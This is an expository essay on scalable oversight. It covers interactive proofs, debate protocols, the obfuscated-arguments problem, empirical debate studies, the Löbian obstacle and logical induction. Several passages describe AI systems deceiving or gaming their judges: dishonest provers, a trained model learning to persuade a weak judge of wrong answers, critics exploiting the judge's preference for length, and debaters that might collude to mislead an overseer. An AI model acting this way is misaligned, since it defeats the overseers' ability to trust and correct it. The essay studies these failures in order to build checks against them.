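An overseer can accept a checked claim without understanding why it is true. Authors can now be in a similar position with their own papers. In *How Will We Judge?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow observes that AI makes it easier to prove theorems and write papers, which leaves departments unsure how to judge an author's part in the work. He quotes a statement from a group of theory faculty asking hiring committees to test candidates' understanding of their own papers more thoroughly than before, for example with a blackboard talk.

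This gap existed before AI. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, he "had nothing," as he recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

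People who want more than the bare conclusion still put a lot of work into making a proof readable. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo called the first version of the 3-SAT proof OpenAI sent him completely unreadable. He and his colleagues produced a clearer version before the release, and they plan a working group to write one that people can read in full.

Understanding helps an overseer decide what else to believe. The checked theorem covers 3-SAT and similar problems with longer clauses. It doesn't speed up the Traveling Salesman problem, even though that problem can be converted into 3-SAT, because, as Fortnow explains, the conversion creates so many extra variables that the gain disappears. An overseer with only the Lean file could easily assume the speedup carries over, since nothing in the file shows that it doesn't.

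## Interactive proofs and debate: checking a stronger reasoner by questioning it

A proof checker has to read every line of a proof, and some claims have no known proof short enough to write down. An overseer that can ask questions may still be able to check such a claim. Suppose a system reports that exactly 41,207 of the 2^100 ways to set 100 switches satisfy a safety rule. Nobody knows a general way to write short proofs of such counts, and the overseer can't try every setting. But it can check the number with about 100 short rounds of questions.

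Complexity theorists call the overseer in such a conversation the verifier and the overseen system the prover. An interactive proof is a set of rules for the conversation. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the two requirements. The verifier should accept a true claim, and it should reject a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does.

### The sum-check protocol with numbers

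We can write the claim about the switches as arithmetic, using 1 for "on", 0 for "off", 1 − x for "not x", and xy for "x and y". The safety rule becomes a polynomial that equals 1 for every safe setting and 0 for every other, so the number of safe settings is the sum of the polynomial's values over all settings. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* uses this conversion with the sum-check protocol to count the solutions of a logical formula.

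A polynomial in two variables is enough to show how the protocol works. We use p(x, y) = 2x²y + x + 3y and do all arithmetic modulo the prime 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 3, 1 and 6, so the correct sum is 10. The table shows the protocol with an honest prover that claims 10 and a dishonest one that claims 11.

| Step | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
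|---|---|---|
| The prover sends a polynomial in x that should equal p(x, 0) + p(x, 1) | 2x² + 2x + 3 | 2x² + 3x + 3 |
| The verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 7 = 10, as claimed | 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed |
| The verifier picks x = 5 at random and works out the value there | 63 | 68 |
| The prover sends a polynomial in y that should equal p(5, y) | 53y + 5 | 58y + 5 |
| The verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 58 = 63, as required | 5 + 63 = 68, as required |
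| The verifier picks y = 10 at random and works out the value there | 30 | 80 |
| The verifier calculates p(5, 10) itself | 30, so it accepts | 30, so it rejects |

The dishonest prover can't send the correct polynomial in the first round, because that polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. It has to send a different one, and two different polynomials of degree 2 or less agree at no more than two of the 101 possible values of x. Unless the verifier picks one of those values, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. There the polynomials have degree 1 and agree at no more than one value of y. The prover's total chance of escaping detection is at most 3/101, or about 3%. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general bound, which is the sum of the degrees divided by the number of possible values. With a 20-digit prime instead of 101, the chance falls below one in 10^18.

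Adding the four numbers directly would have been easier in this small example. But with 100 variables there are about 10^30 values to add, while the verifier still needs only 100 rounds and has to calculate p only once.

The verifier's choices must be unpredictable. A prover that knew the verifier would pick x = 5 could send 2x² + 58x + 26. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 112, which is 11 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is the correct 63. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the conversation. A transcript, unlike a Lean file, is therefore no evidence to someone who doubts that the questions were random.

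### What the verifier learns

Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, meaning an amount bounded by a fixed power of the question's length, however long the calculation takes. If IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, the theorem is

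**IP = PSPACE.**

MIT's *The Power of Interactive Proof Systems* describes sum-check as the main building block of the proof. The verifier's work stays manageable, but the definition of an interactive proof doesn't limit the prover's. According to MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026), the prover in Shamir's protocol needs time exponential in the memory that the original calculation uses.

The verifier learns that the claim is true, with a tiny chance of error, but learns almost nothing about how the prover knows it, such as whether the prover added up all 10^30 values or found a shortcut. The prover's axioms don't matter either, because in sum-check the verifier relies only on a basic fact about polynomials and on its own random choices. An overseer that accepts a Π1 claim because of a proof in a theory S, by contrast, has to assume that S is consistent.

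Con_ZF(N) is the sentence that no ZF proof of N symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. Checking every candidate proof takes time exponential in N but little memory, so deciding Con_ZF(N) is in PSPACE. A powerful enough prover could therefore convince an overseer of Con_ZF(N) in a number of steps polynomial in N, without the overseer having to assume that ZF is consistent. No such protocol covers Con(ZF), which concerns proofs of every length. Interactive proofs save an overseer time but can't make up for an axiom it lacks, because every true claim they can establish is the result of a finite calculation. Even Q proves such a claim, though the proof may be far too long to write down.

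### Human judgement as a black box

The verifier in sum-check needs the polynomial, which it gets from an exact description of the calculation. Questions in scalable oversight often depend on human judgement, which nobody can describe that exactly. Researchers therefore model the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, say that applying the methods behind IP = PSPACE to human judgement would require something like reading the code that implements it.

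Chen and colleagues use the example of a long legal contract that is acceptable only if a person would approve every passage. The verifier can't skip any passage, since the prover could be lying about the one it skips. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for this reason, no protocol with a single prover works for every calculation that consults an oracle.

They then show that one prover is enough if the calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to some fraction ε of the person's answers change. To lie about the result, the prover would then have to lie about many of those answers, and spot checks would find one of the lies. Against provers with realistic computing power, the number of human judgements needed is proportional to 1/ε, however long the calculation is.

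### Debate as first proposed

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different solution, which is to add a second prover that argues against the first. One AI system, the proposer, answers a question and defends its answer. Another, the responder, attacks it. They take turns, and a person reads the exchange and decides who won. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the condition for an answer y to be correct as

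∃p₁ ∀r₁ ∃p₂ ∀r₂ … the judge accepts y,

where the p's are the proposer's arguments and the r's are the responder's. In words, the proposer has an opening argument such that, whatever the reply, it has a next argument such that, whatever the reply, and so on, the judge ends up accepting y. So if both sides play perfectly, the proposer wins exactly when its answer is correct.

Debates of moderate length can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Interactive proofs can settle the same problems, but the result for debate still holds when the judge is a black box.

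The judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits of a suitable debate. For a circuit with about a million gates, that is at most 23 bits.

A code review shows why the judge needs to check so little. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one system that writes a large change to a program and another that looks for faults. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function on that input, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that a different version is installed. The judge only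 has to look up the version number.

This works only if the reviewer can find the fault. The 2018 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei recognised that in practice debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a kind of argument for which that assumption fails. It came up in experiments on debate, and researchers now call it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits a question into parts so that one part is wrong but neither debater can tell which.

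In the standard example, x is the product of two large secret primes, and the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor of x. The honest debater must choose one interval to dispute. The dishonest debater then divides that interval into ten, and the two repeat these steps until a single number is left, which the judge can test.

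The Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that x is not prime without finding a factor, so both debaters know that the argument contains a mistake. But to point to the mistake, the honest debater would have to factor x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If x has 600 digits and the honest debater chooses intervals at random, its chance of ending at a factor is below one in 10^598. The judge can't reject all arguments of this form, because the same argument would be correct for a real prime.

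One response is to require the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. This "doubly efficient" debate, published in 2024, prevents obfuscation, but the debaters can no longer focus on one part of an argument too long to write out.

### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the honest debater no longer has to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits claims into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true.

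1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule, such as "all of them hold" or "most of them hold", determines whether the claim is true. The prover also says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including for combinations of them.
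4. A trusted random process draws answers to the subclaims from these probabilities, and the rule combines them into an answer to the current claim. If the new probabilities don't fit the estimator's earlier one, and the prover named the right direction, the prover gains on average by the size of the mismatch and the estimator loses the same amount.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
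6. After d splits, a person judges the last subclaim. The prover gains if the estimator's probability was off in the direction that the prover named.

The prover also gets a small opening reward if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. The available rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a prover that has been honest throughout can recover earlier losses once the estimator has to give an accurate probability or face the human judge.

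Now suppose the prover claims that ten subclaims all hold, when one fails and neither side can tell which. The estimator assumes that exactly one fails and gives each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with its earlier estimate that the main claim is false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by ten percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim the same way, the estimator spreads the remaining 10% chance of falsehood over ten new subclaims and is off by one point. After five splits the error is 0.00001, and the prover earns about that much. With ρ = 4, an honest prover would earn at least 1/4⁶, or about 0.00024.

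Leaving aside a small fraction of questions, the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts:

**If the prover can answer every subclaim in some stable decomposition, an honest strategy earns it at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.**

**Whatever strategy the prover uses, some estimator limits its average earnings to the share of questions that it answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus an error η.**

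A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one, as long as η is small. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows with 2^(3q) and with 1/η². With ten subclaims per split (q = 10), 2^(3q) is about a billion, so q has to stay small. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one, repeatedly correcting it against the true answers. Nobody has those answers in practice, so training would have to find the estimator without them.

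### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The word "stable" in the theorem has an exact meaning:

**A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.**

Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and 200 of 300 studies do. At least 50 of those 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so the decomposition is stable with ρ = 4. At the other extreme, one wrong step ruins a 300-step mathematical proof, so ρ is 300. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using their protocol for the rest.

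The protocol needs stability only to accept true claims. If the prover has only fragile arguments for a true claim, it loses the debate, because fragile arguments for false claims would look the same. The 2025 definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three new co-authors found and corrected the error in July 2026.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol, which Li and colleagues describe. A proposer splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If a critic shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, the proposer loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those the conclusion depends on. The critic needs to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

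If the main claim is false, a single run exposes the proposer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, five levels deep (d = 5), and ρ = 4, this minimum is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 runs would catch a false claim with at least 95% probability. Each run needs at most one human judgement, while checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take about 9.5 billion. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

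Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better with such an argument if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every available split has sensitivity of at least ρ, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^d human judgements.

This problem affects an important kind of safety claim, such as "This program contains no backdoor." That claim is true only if every part of the program is clean, just as a mathematical proof is valid only if every step is correct. Asking several people about each part would reduce mistakes in judging it, but one hidden backdoor would still make the claim false. An overseer would need another argument for the claim, such as a machine-checked proof about what the program can do.

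### Whether debaters can learn to be right

These theorems all concern how skilled debaters could play. Lechner and colleagues argue for focusing on learning instead, for two reasons. First, debate is meant to be a training method, and training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. Second, they doubt that AI systems will surpass people by solving the hardest problems in PSPACE, which are probably intractable for any physical computer. An AI system's advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't.

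In their model, questions arrive one at a time. The proposer gives an answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. They see the verdicts but are never told the correct answers. Success means giving few wrong answers over the series.

Lechner and colleagues first consider debaters that cooperate. They define the "debate learning dimension" using a tree of every way the series could go. Along each path, they count the wrong answers that the debaters would have given under each judge who fits the verdicts so far. The dimension is the number of mistakes that the worst choice of questions and verdicts can force. They prove that it equals the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without using randomness.

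Opposing debaters can do much worse than cooperating ones. In one example, the debaters face a series of numbered questions, whose answers they know are all no, and one special question whose answer they don't know. For each numbered question, one of two arguments is certain to persuade the judge, but the proposer can't tell which. On the special question, the judge is always right, whatever the debaters argue. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they learn the answer to the special question from the judge's first verdict on it. A proposer that cares only about winning can't avoid losing half the debates over the numbered questions in the worst case. Guessing every time the special question comes up doesn't make its worst case any worse, so it can keep guessing and be wrong half the time.

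The judge's mistakes can also cause the debaters to make many more. For some problems with dimension d, k wrong verdicts force the debaters to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. With d = 10, 100 wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 1,000 mistakes. By contrast, a learner that sees the correct answers, except for 100 corrupted ones, can keep its mistakes to 100 plus a smaller term.

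These are worst cases built from artificial questions, so they don't show that debate training usually fails. But they make it important to measure how reliable the judge is.

### Measurements

Engels and colleagues calculated a 51.7% success rate for debate at a gap of 400 points. This is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, and they note that their curve for debate levels off at about 50%. The rate they calculated for Mafia is much lower, at 13.5%, but a random player almost never wins Mafia or the other games.

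Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success over several stages by multiplying the chances for each stage. For example, four stages that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed 66% of the time. This calculation assumes that the stages are independent. The adversaries were also only following instructions to deceive. The debate game assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

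Experiments from 2026 measure more directly whether debate helps a judge. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people normally use chatbots this way. In earlier experiments that made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges did worse with consultancy than with debate, often because the consultant obscured the evidence.

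In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy produced no improvement. Participants started below the 50% expected from guessing because many held false beliefs, and they finished only a little above it. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

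Results for AI judges were mixed. Without prompting about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the weaker model judged whether the stronger model's answer was correct. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument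 after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

The strongest evidence that debate can help in training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't fall away afterwards. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers.

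But this worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They expect debate training to teach models to exploit the judge unless designers prevent it. They could detect the exploitation here because the mathematics questions had known answers. For questions without known answers, an overseer would need another way to detect it.

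### Getting help without a shared language

In every protocol so far, the two sides agree on what the words mean. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2009) drops this assumption. In one example, a computer has to print a document on an unfamiliar printer. The printer would work for a computer with the right driver, but this computer has no record of which format the printer accepts.

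Their model has three parts: a user, a server and the world around them. A goal is a condition on what happens in the world, such as the document coming out correctly. A server is helpful if some user could achieve the goal with it. The user also needs what they call sensing, a yes-or-no test of whether things are going well. Sensing is safe if it eventually gives a negative result whenever the user is making no progress. It is viable if it keeps giving positive results for some strategy that works with the server. Their main theorem is roughly:

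**If every server in a class is helpful and the user has safe and viable sensing, then a single strategy achieves the goal with every server in the class.**

The user lists all possible ways of communicating with the server and tries them in order, moving on whenever sensing gives a negative result. Safe sensing ensures that the user abandons every approach that fails, and viable sensing ensures that it keeps one that works. The user never has to understand the server or know that it has found the right approach.

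This can take a long time. If a server ignores every message until it receives a 40-bit password, the user may have to try about a trillion passwords. Goldreich and colleagues prove that, for some natural classes of servers, no general strategy can be much faster than trying each possibility. They hope that narrower classes will allow better strategies.

Interactive proofs can provide the sensing. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, recall their earlier result about a user with limited computing power and an all-powerful helper who share no language. The helper can help with exactly the problems in PSPACE. The user guesses a program that translates between the two languages and uses it to conduct an interactive proof with the helper. If the translation is wrong, the checks fail and the user tries another. A bad translation wastes time but is very unlikely to make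 the user accept a false answer.

An AI overseer can often erase the system's memory between questions, an advantage that someone questioning a stranger doesn't have. Goldreich and colleagues point out that a system without memory of earlier questions is like a fixed program, whereas one that keeps its memory can adapt its false answers to those questions. Fixed programs are probably easier to check.

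The theory suits devices like printers, where occasional failures are tolerable, better than it suits dangerous systems. It counts a goal as achieved even if the user fails a finite number of times along the way, but with an AI system one failure might be too many. Sensing also tests only for the stated goal, so a server could achieve the goal while causing harm that the test doesn't cover.

### What the overseer needs in place of an interpretation

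An overseer with an interpretation could reconstruct any step of the system's reasoning. In these protocols, the overseer checks only one value of a polynomial, one subclaim or one printed page, so it needs a reason to expect that a mistake elsewhere would show up there. Sum-check relies on the fact that different polynomials rarely agree. Debate relies on an opponent being able to find the flaw or, if nobody can, on the conclusion surviving a few mistakes. When there is no shared language, the overseer relies on being able to recognise failure when it happens.

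The overseer can rely on these reasons without sharing the system's axioms or understanding its methods. But the dispute has to end in a question that the overseer can judge correctly. If a system asserts Con(PA), for example, no finite number of checks settles the claim, so an overseer who reasons in PA still has to decide whether to assume it.

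## Trusting a reasoner whose conclusions cannot be predicted

Debate and interactive proofs let an overseer question a system about one claim at a time. But sometimes the overseer must approve a reasoner before an operator switches on a new controller, or before an AI system builds its own replacement. That reasoner will face problems nobody has seen yet. An overseer that could work out all the answers in advance would have little use for it.

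Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this problem Vingean reflection in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't predict what much smarter minds will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents the work as part of ensuring that a self-improving AI system stays aligned with human interests. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an odd balance of power in which the first agent decides exactly what successor to build, but the successor is much more intelligent.

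A person can trust a reasoner without being able to predict it. Someone who can't guess a chess program's next move may still be confident that the program will win. This confidence has to come from a general fact about the program, because the person can't inspect its particular moves in advance. For a reasoner that acts on proofs, the natural general fact is that whatever it proves is true.

### The Löbian obstacle

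In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that a successor that reasons as it does will act safely. Suppose the agent reasons in a consistent theory T that includes Peano arithmetic, and that it runs a reactor with 1,000 possible settings. Let safe(n) be the sentence "setting n keeps the temperature below the limit". The agent uses a setting only if it has proved in T that the setting is safe. Before handing control to a faster successor with the same theory and rule, it tries to prove that every setting the successor uses will be safe.

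1. The successor uses setting n only after finding a proof of safe(n) in T. The agent can read this off the successor's design, but it doesn't know which proofs the successor will find.
2. To get from "the successor uses setting n" to "setting n is safe", the agent therefore needs T to prove Prov_T(⌜safe(n)⌝) → safe(n).
3. It needs this for all 1,000 values of n, which is the reflection principle for T, restricted to these sentences.
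4. By Löb's theorem, T proves the sentence in step 2 only if T already proves safe(n).
5. So the agent can approve the successor only if it can prove that all 1,000 settings are safe.

If a single setting is dangerous and T is sound, the agent can't approve the successor. Even if the agent can prove that setting 7, say, is dangerous, it would still have to prove that the successor will never find a proof that setting 7 is safe. That would mean proving that T leaves some sentence unproved, which is the same as proving that T is consistent.

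An agent can approve a successor whose theory is sufficiently weaker than its own. Let T₀ be PA, and let each theory Tₖ₊₁ consist of Tₖ and the reflection principle for Tₖ. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, which can approve one in T₈, and so on down to T₀. The agent in T₀ can't approve a successor that also reasons in T₀. Each successor in this sequence reasons in a weaker theory than the agent that approved it, whereas a self-improving system would be expected to become a stronger reasoner over time.

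None of this stops the agent from simulating its successor. T interprets itself by the translation that leaves every formula unchanged, so the agent could follow the successor's reasoning once it saw the steps. But it cannot prove in advance that those steps will lead to true conclusions. Conversely, an overseer whose theory includes PA can simulate any system it can prove sound, because it can then also prove the system consistent and use the completeness construction.

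### Relying on a logic without endorsing it

Some people think the obstacle rests on a misunderstanding. In one online dispute, a critic accepted Löb's theorem but denied that it matters for trust. The critic argued that an agent acting on its own proofs already relies on its logic being sound, even though it can't prove this, so it can rely on anyone else's proof in that logic too. It could therefore have a subordinate with more computing power find proofs, and act on the results whatever else the subordinate believes.

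The reply distinguished tacit from explicit belief. A chess program tacitly relies on its built-in rules, because they determine its moves, but it has no view on whether they are the right rules. Similarly, an agent built on T tacitly relies on T but can't prove the sentence "T is sound". If we add that sentence as an axiom, the agent can explicitly endorse T, but it then tacitly relies on the stronger theory, which it can't endorse. If we don't add it, the agent can't conclude that a successor using T is safe. The defender of the obstacle kept asking which rule of action the critic wanted to change, and the critic answered that the agent's reasoning would stay the same.

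The critic is right about proofs the agent has in front of it. The agent can check such a proof, repeat its steps and act on the conclusion, and Löb's theorem doesn't interfere. An overseer that shares the system's axioms uses a proof checker in this way. The difficulty arises only when the agent must approve a reasoner before seeing its proofs. Designers could still give the agent a fixed rule, such as "accept any successor that acts only on proofs in T". The rule would work well if T is sound, but the designers would have made the decision to trust T, and the agent could no longer use its own standard of proof to judge successors.

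### An unknown number and a limit on length

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also explored a way to let every agent in a chain use the same theory. In a simple version, the theory T_κ adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom for each formula φ:

**If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.**

The agent now needs a proof in T_κ that its action leads to no harm in the next κ steps, instead of a proof that the action is safe forever. Suppose it takes one safe step and then hands over to a successor with the same rule. The successor will act only if T_κ proves that no harm follows for κ steps, and by the axiom, such a proof implies that no harm follows for at least κ − 1 steps. Together with the agent's own step, that makes κ steps, so the agent can approve the successor. The successor can approve the next one in the same way.

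The theory avoids Löb's theorem because it can't prove that κ is greater than 0. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If they are true when κ is n, then everything T_κ proves is true of n, which makes the axioms true when κ is n + 1. So the theory is sound whichever whole number κ stands for. Someone who accepts this argument can conclude that the chain of agents is safe for any finite number of steps. The agents can't draw that conclusion themselves, because they can't prove that κ isn't 0, in which case their guarantee would cover no steps.

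Another approach limits how long the successor's proofs may be. For any particular sentence φ and any particular length N, T proves the following:

**If φ has a proof in T of at most N symbols, then φ is true.**

T can do this by repeating the proof of φ if there is one, and otherwise by checking every candidate. So the agent in the reactor example can approve a successor that uses only proofs of up to N symbols.

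However, the approval may have to be very long. For the dangerous setting 7, the agent must rule out any proof of a contradiction in T up to roughly N symbols long. Pudlák's lower bounds imply that doing so takes a proof almost N symbols long. An agent that can write only a million symbols therefore can't approve a successor that may use a trillion, even though the successor was meant to think for longer. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a looser version for language models that improve themselves, which replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon.

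### Trust in one's own probabilities

The obstacle concerns proof, and a reasoner might instead judge that its successor is very probably trustworthy. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for reasoners of this kind. But he did not show that such a reasoner could trust itself.

In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a reasoner can have nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. They assign a probability to every sentence of a language that can talk about those same probabilities. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b, the assignment can satisfy this reflection principle:

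**If the probability of φ is strictly between a and b, then the sentence "the probability of φ is strictly between a and b" has probability 1.**

The words "strictly between" keep self-reference from causing a contradiction. Suppose a sentence G is equivalent to "the probability of G is less than 1". If the probability of G were below 1, say 0.9, the reasoner would be certain that this probability is between 0.8 and 0.95. It would then be certain that G is true, which would make the probability 1, so the probability of G must be 1. The reasoner is therefore certain that the probability is less than 1, but also that it is more than 0.99, 0.999, and so on, so it is wrong about its own probability by less than any amount it can name.

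So the reasoner has to give up exact knowledge of its own beliefs, which seems a small loss. A more serious problem is that the theorem shows only that a suitable assignment exists, and Demski and colleagues note that no feasible computation could produce one.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a version that a computer can, in principle, run. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as new proofs come in. The probabilities are like prices in a betting market where a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. By definition, no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

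Many kinds of good reasoning follow from this condition, including some self-trust. A logical inductor doesn't expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this alone is not trust. A reasoner could give a sentence a probability of 50%, expect to become certain that the sentence is true or false, and believe that it will then be wrong every time. Its expected future probability would still be 50%.

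The stronger result excludes such cases. Roughly speaking, given that a logical inductor will later assign a sentence a probability above 95%, its current probability for that sentence is at least 95%. This holds even if the inductor now assigns the sentence a low probability without that condition. The result resembles the reflection principle, with high probability in place of proof.

Paradoxical sentences again limit how far the inductor can trust its future self. Take the sentence "The inductor's future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5." If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor, given that exact value, assigns the sentence a very low probability. But given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns about 0.5. The inductor defers to its future self only when it is given the future probability to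 limited precision.

A logical inductor also comes to trust, in a limited sense, the theory whose proofs it watches. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that no proof of up to f(n) symbols in the theory leads to a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as n grows, and the inductor never needs a proof that the theory is consistent.

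But these guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that the early beliefs of a logical inductor can be almost anything, so an overseer that had to approve a system on day 100 would get no assurance from the theorems. The self-trust is also a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs, after it has thought longer in the same way, and a person overseeing an AI system is not an earlier version of that system.

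### Agents that would leave themselves unchanged

By Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two agents may be a person and an AI system, or one system at two times. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is never motivated to remove it from its later self, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

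Their theorems concern updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent following this theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations. In one version, the agent starts by choosing a policy that specifies a response to every possible observation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification leads to the same behaviour as some policy that doesn't, so it can't score higher.

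As Demski and colleagues admit, this proof avoids the original problem. The agent has already worked out everything its later self will do, so it doesn't have to trust an unpredictable reasoner. They then turn to a version of the agent that chooses a response to one observation at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule.

This agent can have a good reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and we erase its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, red is the better choice now, so it can end up with only $5. It would gain by rewriting its later self to press green.

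The theorem must exclude such traps and needs other strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. Most importantly, the agent must value "I will then do whatever is best" at least as highly as it would if it knew what the best action was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They say the assumption almost violates the principle that trust shouldn't require prediction.

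A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken this assumption. It lets the agent misjudge the value of its future choices and proves that these errors only add up across the steps of the argument. The agent may therefore prefer to modify itself, but the strength of that preference is at most the sum of the errors. If the agent learns well enough, that sum approaches zero on average over time. The proof also needs either further assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations affect each other or a requirement that the agent keep exploring.

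The agent's average error could approach zero even if it never stopped making mistakes, for example if it misjudged a modification on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. That may be acceptable for bets, but one bad self-modification could be permanent.

These theorems also assume that both agents describe the world with the same concepts. In *coherent care*, Demski wants to study cases where the concepts change, which seem important for trust between people and AI systems. Any such theorem would need a way to relate claims in one set of concepts to claims in the other.

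### Ranking agents by the ordinals they know

The results so far leave open how strong an overseer must be to know that a system is truthful. Samuel Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives an answer for idealised agents that only list the facts they know, forever. It ranks these agents by the ordinals they can recognise.

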